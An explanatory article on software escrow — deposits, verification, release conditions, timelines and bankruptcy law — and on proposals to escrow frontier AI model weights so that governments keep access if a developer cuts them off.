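# Software escrow and proposals to escrow frontier model weights

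## What software escrow is and what it would mean for an AI model

In software escrow, a vendor deposits a program's source code, the human-readable text programmers use to build the program, with a neutral agent. The agent keeps the code secret and gives it to the customer only if an agreed event occurs, usually a failure by the vendor such as bankruptcy or ending support. Until then, the customer has only the running program.

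Some proposals would do something similar for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies develop them, and most keep them on servers they control. A business or government that relies on one can therefore lose access to it through the vendor's decision, the vendor's collapse or an order from the vendor's own government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines one such loss, which affected users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Under an escrow, an agent would already hold a copy of the model when access was lost.

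### Why the running program is not enough

Most programs exist in two forms. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Conley and Bryan (1985), in *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy*, explained that customers usually need only the object code to run the software, and that most would learn very little about the program by examining it. A company can use object code to run its payroll every month, for example, but when the tax rules change or an error turns up in the overtime calculation, nobody there can find the line to alter.

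Raymond's 2007 paper *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe. If the chef dies, diners lose the dish unless they have the recipe, which any skilled chef could use to cook it again.

Reconstructing source code from object code is possible in principle. Clarke (1994), in *When Your Software Supplier Lets You Down*, thought it feasible for a small and crucial program, given enough clever people and the money to pay them. But a complex commercial application runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, and object code lacks the comments and meaningful names that tell a programmer what each part is for. Clarke ruled out reconstruction at that scale. That was a judgement about the tools of 1994, and Conley and Bryan had noted in 1985 that the tools were improving.

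Vendors withhold source code partly because anyone who has it can copy the program and disguise the copying, or use its methods in a competing product. A vendor who lets the code circulate may also lose trade secret protection. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, notes in its guide to escrow that a customer without the source code will probably have to return to the vendor for fixes and upgrades, and that this work can earn the vendor more than the original licence did.

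The customer has just as much reason to worry about losing support for the software. When a supplier goes into receivership, the receiver seizes the source code, if it can be found, and sells it to repay creditors. The buyer may not intend to serve the supplier's existing customers. Clarke suspected that suppliers collapsed far less often than they withdrew a product, dropped support for a particular machine or lost the few people who understood the code. A maintenance contract lets the customer sue in such cases, but suing doesn't get the software repaired.

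### The three parties and their contracts

The depositor is the vendor who places the material in escrow, the beneficiary is the customer entitled to it, and the escrow agent is the third party that holds it. A release condition is an event, named in the agreement, that entitles the beneficiary to the deposit.

Two contracts normally govern the arrangement. The licence, between vendor and customer, grants the right to run the software. The escrow agreement specifies what is deposited, which events release it and what the beneficiary may then do with it. Virginia's state procurement manual (VITA, *Bankruptcy of supplier*) recommends a separate escrow agreement that cross-references the licence, because of American bankruptcy law.

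After release, the beneficiary may use the material only for a permitted purpose, typically to maintain and improve the software, under the terms in *Understanding Software and Technology Escrows* (2022), a guide from the American escrow agent EscrowTech. The beneficiary does not become the material's owner and should keep it confidential. The licence still governs the repaired program. The agreement may also allow the beneficiary to hire contractors or share programmers with other beneficiaries in the same position.

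Escrow agreements come in single-customer and multi-customer versions. In a single-customer agreement, the vendor, the customer and the agent all sign, and the agent holds the deposit for that customer alone. This suits software that a vendor has written or adapted for one buyer. In a multi-customer agreement, the vendor and the agent sign one contract and place one deposit, and each customer joins later by signing a short form. At EscrowTech, that form can set different release conditions for different customers, though all of them would receive the same material. A multi-customer agreement would suit a frontier model better because the developer serves the same version to many users. A government could still use its own form to ask for special terms.

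Whether a vendor agrees to escrow depends a good deal on its bargaining power. Pinsent Masons gives Microsoft as an example of a company that would not put its off-the-shelf products into escrow for its millions of users, and considers a vendor more likely to agree when it has written bespoke software or expects large fees. Raymond likewise saw the pressure to accept escrow as strongest when a big customer deals with a small developer. Frontier AI companies look more like Microsoft than like a small developer, which is one reason to expect that a government would have to request escrow.

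Conley and Bryan say a customer should want four things from any escrow agreement: a deposit complete enough for someone else to understand the software, a new deposit whenever the software changes, verification by a technically competent party, and immediate handover if the vendor defaults. The vendor wants the material kept secure and wants to keep ownership of every copy.

### Where the practice came from

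Long before software existed, people left money or title deeds in escrow with a third party until a sale went through. Escrow came to be used for software because of how the industry protected its products. *Not All Bad* (Campbell-Kelly, 2005) dates the first commercial program products to the mid-1960s and argues that trade secrecy became endemic because software patents were not generally available then. Early computer makers had often given programs away to help sell their machines. As hardware grew cheaper and software came to account for most of a system's cost, vendors turned to restrictive licences, and by the time Conley and Bryan were writing, few regularly handed out source code.

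At first, a bank or law firm could act as the escrow agent. Conley and Bryan wrote that computer consultancies had recently begun advertising themselves as professional escrow agents and offering to check the deposits too. According to Clarke, a service had been available in Britain since 1983. Nycum, Kenfield and Keenan were already raising doubts in their 1984 article *Debugging Software Escrow: Will It Work When You Need It?*

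Software escrow is now an established, if small, industry. NCC Group, a British security company, once called itself the world's largest software escrow provider. In May 2026 it completed the sale of its escrow business, Escode, to funds managed by the investment firm TDR Capital (NCC Group, 2026). The price was £275 million, according to *TDR Capital to Acquire Escode from NCC Group*, a notice from the buyer's lawyers, Paul, Weiss.

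### Weights, inference and the serving stack

A developer creates an AI model by writing a program that describes its structure and then training it on a very large body of data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers called the model weights. The weights hold what the model has learned and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, determine how it prioritises different parts of its input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

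Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. In rough outline, a language model's tokenizer cuts the user's text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. The computer turns each number into a longer list of numbers and passes these lists through the model's layers, combining them with the weights at each layer. This produces a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The computer picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

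The serving stack is the software that does this at scale. It loads the weights, spreads them over many chips and answers users' requests. The largest models don't fit on one chip. Even at one byte per number, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single chip's memory can hold. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors that AI systems use. Commercial developers also add safeguards, meaning the classifiers, filters and monitoring that limit misuse.

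A model's weights can be released or withheld separately from its software. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives the example of a developer who publishes the inference code but keeps the weights closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Researchers sometimes define the term more strictly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves it for models that come with the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. That list is useful for escrow, because a beneficiary who received only the weights would have to reconstruct the rest.

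### Three ways to reach a model

Most customers use a frontier model through the vendor's interface. Their software sends a request over the internet to machines the vendor controls and receives an answer, while the weights stay with the vendor.

A customer may instead use a cloud host, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that offers models from several developers in its own data centres. This can simplify billing and keep data in a chosen country, but the customer still holds no copy of a closed model. It also gives little protection against losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June 2026, customers of the large cloud platforms lost the affected models at the same time as everyone else.

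Finally, a customer can run the model on its own machines, which requires both the weights and enough hardware. Some models are available in more than one way. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, both for download and through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Escrow of weights is in effect a promise that a customer who depends on the vendor or a cloud host could move to its own machines, or to those of an operator it trusts, if the usual access ended.

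### Publication, backups and key escrow

A developer who publishes weights gives them to everybody at once and cannot take them back. In escrow, the developer gives them to one agent, who passes them to a named beneficiary only if a release condition is met. The difference narrows once the agent releases the weights. A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, update the safeguards or cut off an abusive account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The same would hold for a copy that a government received from an escrow agent and ran on its own machines, and the developer would then have to rely almost entirely on a contract.

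An ordinary backup is a copy that an organisation keeps of something it already has. A developer's backups of its weights don't help a customer who has no right to them. A government can back up an open-weight model itself, without an escrow agent, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to do so, keeping the weights in local storage with enough computing capacity to serve the model. Escrow matters for closed models, whose weights the customer has never held.

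Key escrow has a similar name but a different purpose. In key escrow, a third party holds the keys to encrypted data so that the police or another authority can read private messages under certain conditions, such as a court order. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* covers the history of this policy in the United States, where it failed. An escrow of source code or model weights holds the vendor's own product, so it doesn't give anyone access to private messages.

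### What the holder of the weights has

In one important way, model weights are closer to object code than to source code, although the term "escrow" suggests otherwise. A programmer cannot read through a trillion numbers and correct the faulty one. The Abundance Institute also compared weights to object code in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quoted in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It said that both kinds of file convey information to a machine, which in the case of weights is running an inference engine. The institute was arguing that publishing weights is protected speech, but the comparison is also fair as a technical description. The model's equivalent of source code would be the training program, the data and the experience of the people who ran the training.

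However, the comparison understates what a holder of weights can do. *MAIAM* lists several changes that a holder can make without the developer's help or knowledge. The holder can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples to change its behaviour), compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware, or build the model into an agent that uses other software. Object code allows much less of this. A programmer generally has to understand a program before repairing it, whereas a holder of weights can alter a model without understanding how it works.

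All of this takes machines and skilled people. Customers of ordinary software have the same problem on a smaller scale, and some don't negotiate for escrow because they lack the staff to host and maintain the code, according to the National Law Review. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that a fallback for a model requires the weights, but that the weights alone are not enough. A competent programmer can use source code to maintain a product after its maker has gone, but it is unclear what a government could do in a crisis with a frontier model's weights if it lacked the developer's software, hardware, updates and staff.

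## What is deposited and how it is checked

A competent programmer would often struggle to produce a working program from source code alone. The Society for Computers and Law's *Investing in business continuity* (2000) therefore advises customers to define the deposit broadly, to include anything a reasonably skilled programmer would need to understand, maintain and correct the software. Vendors tend to prefer a shorter definition, such as "source code and related materials", which leaves a lot of room for later disputes.

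### From source code to a running program

Suppose the company with the faulty overtime calculation has lost its payroll vendor and received the deposit. Its programmers can find and correct the wrong line in the source code, but to rebuild the program they need the vendor's build scripts, the commands that compile the files in the right order and combine them. ASIS International's *With IT You Get Escrow* (2005), an article by an executive of the escrow agent Iron Mountain, describes a deposit that contained no build instructions. Writing them cost a further $80,000. Even when the deposit includes the scripts, they may refer to servers inside the vendor's network. *What is software verification*, a page from the escrow agent Codekeeper, lists this as a common fault.

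The programmers also need the right compiler and other tools. According to EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004), the vendor can leave out tools that anyone can buy if it lists the exact versions. That works less well for an old deposit, because the listed version may no longer be on sale.

Most programs contain components from other companies, and the vendor may not have the source code for them or the right to put it in escrow. EscrowTech gives the example of a spell checker inside a word processor. The vendor can try to negotiate escrow rights with the component's maker. If that fails, the customer may be able to get support directly from the maker or find a substitute. *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from the escrow agent Escode, recommends a software bill of materials, which lists every outside component so that programmers who take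 over the software at least know what to look for. They may still need to buy licences.

Once built, the program needs its configuration, the settings that connect it to databases and other systems. Without them, the payroll program might compile but fail to find the employee records. A vendor can avoid some of this trouble by also depositing an image of the complete working setup, which the customer can start as it is.

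Documentation is harder to specify because the vendor may never have written it. Some contracts demand "schematics" or a "statement of principles of operation", and EscrowTech warns that the vendor's programmers may have no idea what these terms mean. The parties have to agree on whether the vendor must write new documents for the escrow and who pays for them.

The deposit should also contain any passwords, licence keys and decryption keys that the software requires. The ASIS International article describes a retailer that had escrowed licence keys so that it could add cash registers. A check showed that the keys couldn't activate any. When a vendor insists on encrypting the deposit, EscrowTech suggests that the agent test a copy of the customer's decryption key and then destroy the copy. Otherwise the customer might not discover a bad key until after the release.

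The Society for Computers and Law also suggests including the names and contact details of the people who wrote the software. The list costs almost nothing and could save weeks of work if the vendor goes bankrupt, because the customer may be able to hire its programmers. It is much less useful if the vendor has dropped the product but still employs them.

### How far behind a deposit can fall

All of this material becomes outdated as the vendor changes the product. In negotiations, according to the Society for Computers and Law, a vendor might at first offer a new deposit only when the customer asks, and at most once a year, while a customer would want one automatically within a fixed period after every release. Under the standard NCC terms that Pinsent Masons describes, the vendor had 30 days to make the first deposit, and NCC then requested replacements at set intervals.

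If a vendor releases a new version of a product every Monday and updates the escrow deposit every 13 weeks, on a release day, the escrowed copy matches the live product for the first week and then falls one more release behind each week. By the Sunday before the next deposit, it is twelve releases behind and almost 13 weeks old. If the vendor failed on a random day, the copy would be six releases behind on average.

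That is the result when the vendor is punctual. The same arithmetic gives the worst case for some other schedules:

| Update schedule | Releases behind, just before the next deposit arrives | Age of the escrowed copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly, on time | 12 | 13 weeks |
| Quarterly, but each deposit arrives 30 days after the vendor copied the code | 17 | 17 weeks |
| Quarterly, with one deposit missed | 25 | 26 weeks |
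| Once a year | 51 | 52 weeks |

A missed deposit is quite likely in the cases that matter most, because a vendor that is short of money and staff will probably neglect its escrow duties before it closes. EscrowTech thinks a diligent customer can prevent this. The agent should notify the customer of every update it receives, so that a customer who installs a new version without getting a notice knows to complain.

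If the deposit is twelve releases behind, a customer who runs the program on its own machines is inconvenienced but can keep using the current version. A customer of hosted software would have to go back to the deposited version, which lacks twelve weeks of corrections and security fixes. If the vendor has reorganised the database since the deposit, the old program may not be able to read the new data.

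Automatic copying removes most of the delay. Escode offers daily updates from code-hosting services such as GitHub, so the escrowed copy of a product updated weekly would rarely be more than a day behind. However, vendors often keep passwords and live data elsewhere, where an automatic copy of the code would miss them. The newest version may also contain a serious error, and the Society for Computers and Law suggests keeping the previous one in escrow as well.

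### Levels of verification

The customer can't inspect the deposit before its release. Verification means having the agent or another specialist test whether the deposit is complete and will produce working software. A European guide from 1999 described a standard check of the files, a full check that included compiling and testing the program, and a bespoke check with whatever else the parties agreed, according to Weigl, Binder and colleagues, in *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*. Agents have since divided the work more finely. The five levels in Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* are typical:

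| Level | What the agent does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File list | Opens the files, scans for viruses and checks for decryption keys | Damaged, infected or unreadable files | Whether they are the right files |
| Inventory | Looks for build instructions and lists the tools, components and hardware required | Missing instructions and components | Whether the instructions work |
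| Trial build | Recreates the vendor's development environment and compiles the program | Broken scripts and missing components | Whether this is the version the customer uses |
| Binary comparison | Compares the result with the files the customer runs | Old or incorrect source code | Whether the new build runs properly |
| Full usability test | Runs the new build in a copy of the live environment | Faults in operation and missing settings | Faults the tests don't cover, and code that outsiders can't follow |

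Even if a deposit is genuine, the files being compared may not match exactly, because two compiler versions can produce different object code from the same source and some files record the time of the build.

Weigl and colleagues tested a program they had written to help verify deposits on aTunes, an open-source music player with 81,915 lines of code. The player compiled without trouble. Once they used the right compiler and excluded the build records, the result matched the official release, apart from some files for other operating systems. By most escrow agents' standards, this would be a good deposit. Yet the researchers found no description of the player's overall design, and their tool flagged 88 files that seemed to depend on something outside it. Of these, 71 appeared to contact web services, some to fetch information about the music. The Linux version also relied on separate audio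 programs that were missing from the deposit. A trial build would not reveal these dependencies, because the player needs them only when it runs.

A service that runs on someone else's servers can't be deposited, so the agent can only warn the customer about it. The researchers also wanted agents to check whether someone unfamiliar with the code could maintain it, for example by measuring how complicated it is and how well the comments explain it. Even the full check in the European guide left much of this out.

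### What verification costs

Escode charges from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification, depending on the depth of the test, and doesn't publish a price for each level. Setting up the escrow costs £750 to £1,250, and the annual fee is £1,400 to £1,850. The first year therefore costs from £3,650 to more than £18,100. Codekeeper checks for free that the expected materials are present. In 2005, the Iron Mountain executive said escrow and verification together cost just under 5 percent of the cost of the code.

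These are small sums for a bank or a government, but each pays for a test of only one deposit. At Escode's lowest price, without a discount, checking every release of a product updated weekly would cost £78,000 a year. Testing four quarterly deposits at £15,000 each would cost £60,000. A customer might reasonably settle for one thorough test a year, but then the last copy anyone had built could be 51 releases old.

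The customer usually pays for verification, though the contract can shift some of the cost. Overly and Karlyn, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, recommend charging the vendor if its deposit fails. Under a stricter approach in DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing*, a set of US Defense Department training slides, the buyer tests the deposit first and pays the licence fee only once the vendor has complied. This gives the buyer strong leverage over the initial deposit but less over later updates, because the vendor has already been paid.

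### How often deposits prove incomplete

The best-known figures on escrow deposits are that 66 percent are incomplete and 92 percent need additional input from programmers. They seem to have first appeared in IDG Research Services' *How to Minimize Risk with a Software Vendor ‘Prenup’* (2008), a white paper that Iron Mountain sponsored. The paper credits them to "Iron Mountain Digital statistics" but doesn't give the number of deposits the company had examined, the period covered, or the definition of incomplete. The figures are separate from the paper's survey, which asked 174 readers of CIO magazine and 35 current or prospective Iron Mountain customers about their use of escrow.

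By April 2009, the headline of Iron Mountain's press release *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) was presenting the figures as the findings of a "study". Other, undated company pages give different numbers. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76 percent of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. Its *Enterprise escrow best practices report* repeats this figure and adds that the deposits would not compile without the developers' help. In a supplier directory for personnel managers, Iron Mountain cited unnamed "studies" for a figure of 80 to 90 percent.

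Iron Mountain used these figures to sell verification, and it had a large financial interest in them. In 2021 it agreed to sell its escrow and verification business to NCC Group for $220 million, according to Codekeeper, a competitor. The figures may still be right, since a big escrow agent sees more deposits than anyone else, and the cases of the missing build instructions and the useless licence keys are believable. But customers probably pay to test their most complicated software, which may have more gaps than the average deposit.

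It is also unclear how serious the gaps were. A missing password would presumably make a deposit incomplete even if the vendor could supply it in five minutes, but could make it worthless once the vendor had gone. If the 66 and 92 percent describe the same deposits, at least 26 percent were complete by Iron Mountain's definition and still needed a programmer's help.

Some deposits pass verification. The ASIS International article reports that New Jersey's public transport authority had its fare-collection software checked and found everything it needed. Trans World Entertainment, an American music retailer, had verified the software for its in-store listening stations before the developer went out of business, and kept the stations running. Both accounts come from the Iron Mountain executive, who had a commercial interest in promoting verification.

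There is little independent evidence on how often deposits fail. The aTunes trial had public research funding, though one of its authors worked for a software testing company, and it tested only one open-source program, which isn't enough to establish a failure rate. No independent study appears to have measured that rate across a proper sample of deposits. An unverified deposit probably lacks something, but there is no good evidence that two-thirds of them do.

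### Escrow for hosted software

Customers of hosted software, or software as a service (SaaS), don't receive even the object code. The program and the customer's data are kept in a data centre, where the vendor often rents space from a cloud company. Most customers use frontier models this way. If the vendor stops paying the cloud company, the service can shut down long before anyone has built a replacement from source code. Van de Zande and Jansen (2011), in *Business Continuity Solutions for SaaS Customers*, observed that customers often neglected this risk, even for software they needed for critical work.

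A deposit for hosted software has to cover the cloud environment as well. Escode's deposits include administrator passwords for the vendor's cloud account, regular copies of the customer's data, and scripts that set up the servers and networks. At extra cost, the parties can prepare a copy of the whole service that is ready to switch on.

Passwords offer the quickest way to restore service, since the environment already exists. Escrow London, another agent, recommends depositing them when the vendor runs a separate system for each customer. After release, the customer can try to take over the cloud account or copy the system to a new one. In a shared system, the same password might expose other customers' data. Passwords also stop working when the vendor changes them or the cloud company closes the account. The scripts avoid that problem by building a new environment elsewhere, but the customer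 then has to find computing capacity and load its data, and it loses anything entered since the data was last copied.

For products built on another company's AI model, Escode suggests depositing the key that gives access to the model. This deposit is weaker still, because the key stops working if the model's owner cuts off access.

Some escrow agents also watch for early signs that a vendor is in trouble. The Society for Computers and Law's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment* describes an NCC service that monitored the vendor's payments to its cloud company. After an irregular payment, NCC would secure a copy of the data or the live environment in case the situation got worse.

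Escrow Alliance's Dutch draft contract, *Continuïteitsverklaring Service Provider* (2022), also binds the hosting company. It concerns ScreenIT, a system for the foundation that runs the Netherlands' population screening programmes. The host must send the escrow agent copies of any correspondence about unpaid bills. The agent then gives the vendor 14 days to pay. If the vendor neither pays nor agrees a payment plan with the host, the agent hands over the deposit and asks the host to continue the service for the foundation.

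The host must then keep hosting for at least six months, funded by a prepayment or bank guarantee that the vendor has arranged in advance. The vendor bases the amount on the last six months' invoices, plus 10 percent, and the parties check it every three months. If the money won't last six months, the host may stop sooner. The foundation doesn't have to pay the vendor's old debts, and the host can't withdraw once it has begun serving the foundation directly.

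This gives the foundation time to find a new vendor or learn to run the system, without having to rebuild anything on the first day. It depends on the host being able and willing to continue. The guarantee covers a vendor that can't pay its bills, but it wouldn't keep the service running if a government ordered the host to stop.

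## When the deposit is released, and what bankruptcy law does to it

A beneficiary's protection depends heavily on how the parties word the release conditions. Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) lists three standard ones: the vendor breaches the licence agreement, stops operating as a normal business, or goes bankrupt. Customers and vendors change this list in almost all the agreements they submit for legal review.

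### Release conditions

Bankruptcy was the leading cause of releases at the end of the dot-com boom, but by 2018 lack of support had overtaken it in Escode's ranking. Joint instructions, in which the vendor and the customer both tell the agent to hand over the deposit, came third. Escode gives no numbers, but the ranking fits Clarke's suspicion that suppliers dropped products far more often than they collapsed.

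The main contract normally defines lack of support, for example as a failure to repair a critical fault within a set number of days. Release conditions based on breach can be narrower than they sound. A contract submitted to Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018), for the software of the state police's video gaming division, had an Iron Mountain escrow form attached. Under that form, a breach allows release only if it forces the customer to take over the vendor's work to keep the system running. Answering fault reports late would probably not be enough.

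Other forms are much broader. The escrow agent SourceFile (2000) offered a release condition that covered any event showing, with reasonable certainty, the vendor's "inability or unwillingness" to meet its obligations. A government worried about losing access to a frontier model would want the word "unwillingness", because a solvent developer can still refuse to serve a customer.

Parties argue most about release conditions that affect a healthy vendor. According to Heather Meeker's guide to technology licensing, excerpted in Contreras's *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), vendors seldom resist release on liquidation (Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code). They are more likely to resist release on reorganisation (Chapter 11), because the company keeps trading and may go on supporting its software. They are also wary of conditions tied to maintenance, especially if those duties are vague.

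A change of ownership is the hardest release condition to obtain. Meeker calls it a "poison pill" because buying the vendor would trigger the release of its source code to customers. A customer might still have good reasons to ask for it. A new owner may want the vendor's staff or patents but not its product, and a government might object to the new owner's nationality.

Escode calls the withdrawal of a product "product bankruptcy" and notes that it often follows a merger. This condition needs careful wording for a frontier model, because developers regularly retire old versions and move customers to newer ones. The agent would have to release weights frequently if every retirement counted, but if only the end of the whole service counted, a government would have no claim when the developer switched off the version it had tested and approved.

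The conditions also differ in how easily a customer could prove them:

| Release condition | Who can prove it, and with what | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bankruptcy filed by the vendor | Anyone, from the court record | The same day |
| Bankruptcy forced by creditors | Anyone, from the court record | After 60 days under the Louisiana form, if the court has not dismissed or stayed the case |
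| Insolvency without a court case | Mainly the vendor and its creditors, from accounts and unpaid bills | Weeks or months |
| Ceasing business | The customer, from closed offices, unanswered calls or the company register | Days if the vendor vanishes, months if it winds down |
| Failure to support | The customer, from its own log of fault reports | Once the repair period in the contract ends |
| Other material breach | The customer, from the contract and correspondence | Often only after arbitration |
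| Failure to update the deposit | The agent, from its own records | As soon as the deadline passes |
| Change of ownership | Anyone, if the parties announce the sale | The day of the announcement, or much later for a private sale |
| Withdrawal of the product | The customer, from the vendor's notice | The day of the notice, if the contract counts notice as withdrawal |

A vendor's failure to update the deposit deserves more attention than it gets, because it is easy to prove and may be the earliest sign of trouble. Escrow London's *Two Party Multi Beneficiary Escrow Agreement*, an English contract for a program called ABCpdf, makes it a release condition. The Louisiana form doesn't list it separately. However, a release on this ground would give the customer an outdated copy, because the vendor has not deposited a new one.

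### From the request to the release

The beneficiary first tells the agent in writing that a release condition has occurred. Under the Escrow London agreement, an officer of the beneficiary must swear a statutory declaration setting out the facts and attach whatever evidence the beneficiary has. The agent sends the vendor a copy and waits for a reply.

Neither Escrow London nor Iron Mountain has to check whether the customer's account is true. If the vendor stays silent until the deadline, the agent hands over the deposit, so the customer has to prove its case only if the vendor objects.

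To object to a release under the Louisiana form, the vendor only has to send a signed letter on company letterhead stating that the condition has not occurred or that the vendor has fixed the problem. The letter needn't include evidence. The agent must then keep holding the deposit until the two sides agree, the vendor withdraws its objection, or an arbitrator or court decides. Contreras observes that agents are risk-averse and that almost any objection will usually block a release until a court orders it.

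The deposit is therefore released fastest when the vendor has disappeared and nobody is left to write the letter. Release is slow when the vendor is solvent, has lawyers and doesn't want to hand over the deposit, as would be the case with a frontier developer that had decided to stop serving a government.

The Louisiana form sends disputes to arbitration in Boston. The vendor and the customer each choose an arbitrator, and those two choose the person who decides the case. Each side may file at most ten pages, and the hearing may last at most two days. The agent can also start an interpleader, a lawsuit in which someone holding disputed property asks a court to decide who gets it. Escrow London's agreement instead calls for 30 days of talks, followed by a binding decision from an independent barrister or solicitor, whose fee the loser pays.

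Raymond describes a less common arrangement called release on demand, in which the agent hands over the deposit as soon as the customer notifies it that a release condition has occurred. A vendor that disagrees has to sue afterwards. This would suit a government in a crisis far better than the usual procedure. A frontier developer would have strong reason to refuse it, because a court could order the government to return the weights but could not ensure that every copy was recovered.

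Unpaid fees can also hold up a release. Under the Louisiana form, the agent may require payment of its outstanding fees before releasing the deposit, and if they stay unpaid for 30 days after a warning, it can end the agreement. Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, considered non-payment the most common reason escrow arrangements fail, and recommended that the customer have the right to pay the agent directly and deduct the amount from what it owes the vendor.

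If American export controls apply to the deposit, the beneficiary must also certify that the release would comply with them. The agent has no duty to perform if a new law makes its role unlawful, which would matter a great deal if the vendor's government had ordered the cut-off.

### How long a release takes

The table below gives a rough timetable based on the deadlines in the two contracts. It counts calendar days from the customer's request, and assumes that everyone uses all the time available and that there are no public holidays. The Louisiana form sets no deadline for arbitration, so the table allows 30 days to choose the arbitrators and 60 days for the written arguments, hearing and decision.

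| Step | Louisiana form | Escrow London agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer requests the deposit | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Agent notifies the vendor | Day 7 | Day 0 |
| Vendor's time to object ends | Day 35 | Day 28 |
| **Release if the vendor hasn't objected** | **Day 35** | **Day 28** |
| Compulsory talks end | None | Day 58 |
| Arbitrator or expert in place | Day 65 (assumed) | Day 72 |
| Decision | Day 125 (assumed) | Day 93 |
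| Vendor's last chance to repair the breach ends | None | Day 121 |
| **Release after a dispute** | **Day 125** | **Day 121** |

The parties could save two weeks under the English agreement by naming the expert at once, which would bring the release forward to day 107. But the vendor still gets 28 days to repair the breach after losing the dispute. It could contest a valid claim for three months, lose, then resume support and keep its source code in escrow.

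The release process often starts late as well. When creditors file to force an American vendor into bankruptcy, the Louisiana form's 60-day wait delays even an uncontested release until about 95 days after the filing. A claim for lack of support can start only after the repair period in the main contract ends.

A company whose installed payroll program still runs may be able to tolerate a month's wait, but a government that had lost a hosted model would have nothing to use in the meantime. Meeker advises customers to press for fast arbitration, because source code that arrives a year after the fault is of little use.

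Another weakness of the Escrow London agreement, which covers multiple customers, is that the vendor can remove any customer for any reason with 30 days' notice. An uncontested release takes 28 days, so the customer would have just enough time to obtain the deposit if it acted immediately. If the vendor objected, it could try to remove the customer during the dispute. The customer would argue that it kept any rights it had already acquired, but might have to do so in court. A government joining a multi-customer agreement for a frontier model would need to have this clause deleted.

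The customer can't expect much compensation from the agent if something goes wrong. The Louisiana form caps the agent's liability for ordinary mistakes at one year's fees. For a basic account with one beneficiary, the listed annual fees total $2,000.

### The licence to use what is released

Receiving the source code doesn't give a customer the right to use it. Copying or changing a program normally requires the copyright owner's permission, and an ordinary licence to run the object code may not cover the source. The contracts therefore need a separate licence for the released material.

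These licences usually cover maintenance only, and some add further restrictions. Under the Escrow London agreement, a customer can't use the source code on anyone else's behalf and must return or destroy every copy when the main licence properly ends. The Louisiana form allows use only to continue the benefits the customer had under the main contract.

Such terms would fit model weights badly. A licence to maintain and correct a program makes sense when the customer already has the right to run it, but a customer of a hosted model has no right to run the weights. The customer would need explicit permission to copy them onto its own machines, run them for a stated group of users, fine-tune them and hire an outside operator. A ban on use for anyone else's benefit could prevent a ministry from running the model for hospitals or local councils.

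The tense of the licence matters too. Meeker recommends "Licensor hereby grants", with a condition that the customer may use its rights only after a release. If the contract instead provides that the vendor "shall grant" a licence later, the customer may have to ask a court to force the vendor to grant it, which courts are reluctant to do.

Westermeier gives the same advice because of bankruptcy law, which protects only the rights a customer already has when the vendor files. The paper also recommends that the customer get permission in advance to hire the vendor's programmers, since many contracts forbid it, and to reverse engineer the program. If the deposit were out of date, the customer could compare it with the version in use and try to reconstruct the changes.

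Under the Louisiana form, a release ends the escrow agreement, and Escode treats this as the normal result. The customer receives a single copy and no later deposits, so it has to get anything missing from the vendor, which may be bankrupt or hostile by then.

### When an American vendor files for bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is a standard reason to release the deposit, but filing for it also gives an American vendor new ways to resist the release. A filing places the vendor's property in an estate for the benefit of its creditors. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the property, while in Chapter 11 the vendor usually keeps control and has most of a trustee's powers.

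One of these powers concerns executory contracts, under which both sides still have important duties to perform. Most software licences qualify, because the vendor still owes support and the customer still owes fees and confidentiality. Section 365(a) of the U.S. Code's *Executory contracts and unexpired leases* allows the trustee to assume or reject such a contract with the court's approval. A trustee who assumes the contract keeps it in force, but must first fix most existing defaults or give adequate assurance of doing so promptly. If the trustee rejects it, the estate stops performing, and the customer is left with a claim for money against a company that can't pay its debts.

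The 1985 Lubrizol case showed how harsh this could be. Lubrizol, an American chemical company, had a licence to use a metal-coating process belonging to Richmond Metal Finishers. About a year after granting the licence, Richmond filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and rejected the licence, hoping to sell or license the process on better terms. The appeals court allowed the rejection, and Lubrizol, as Contreras recounts, lost the use of a technology it had already paid a significant amount for.

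Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which stops almost everyone from taking or exercising control over the estate's property without the court's permission. The estate includes property "wherever located and by whomever held", so a trustee could argue that the estate includes a deposit in an escrow agent's vault. Lawyers whom Raymond cites warned in the 1980s that the agent might have to hand the deposit back. A customer that acts on its contract without asking the court takes a risk. The buyer Codex had to pay punitive damages after it cancelled an agreement with a bankrupt equipment maker this way.

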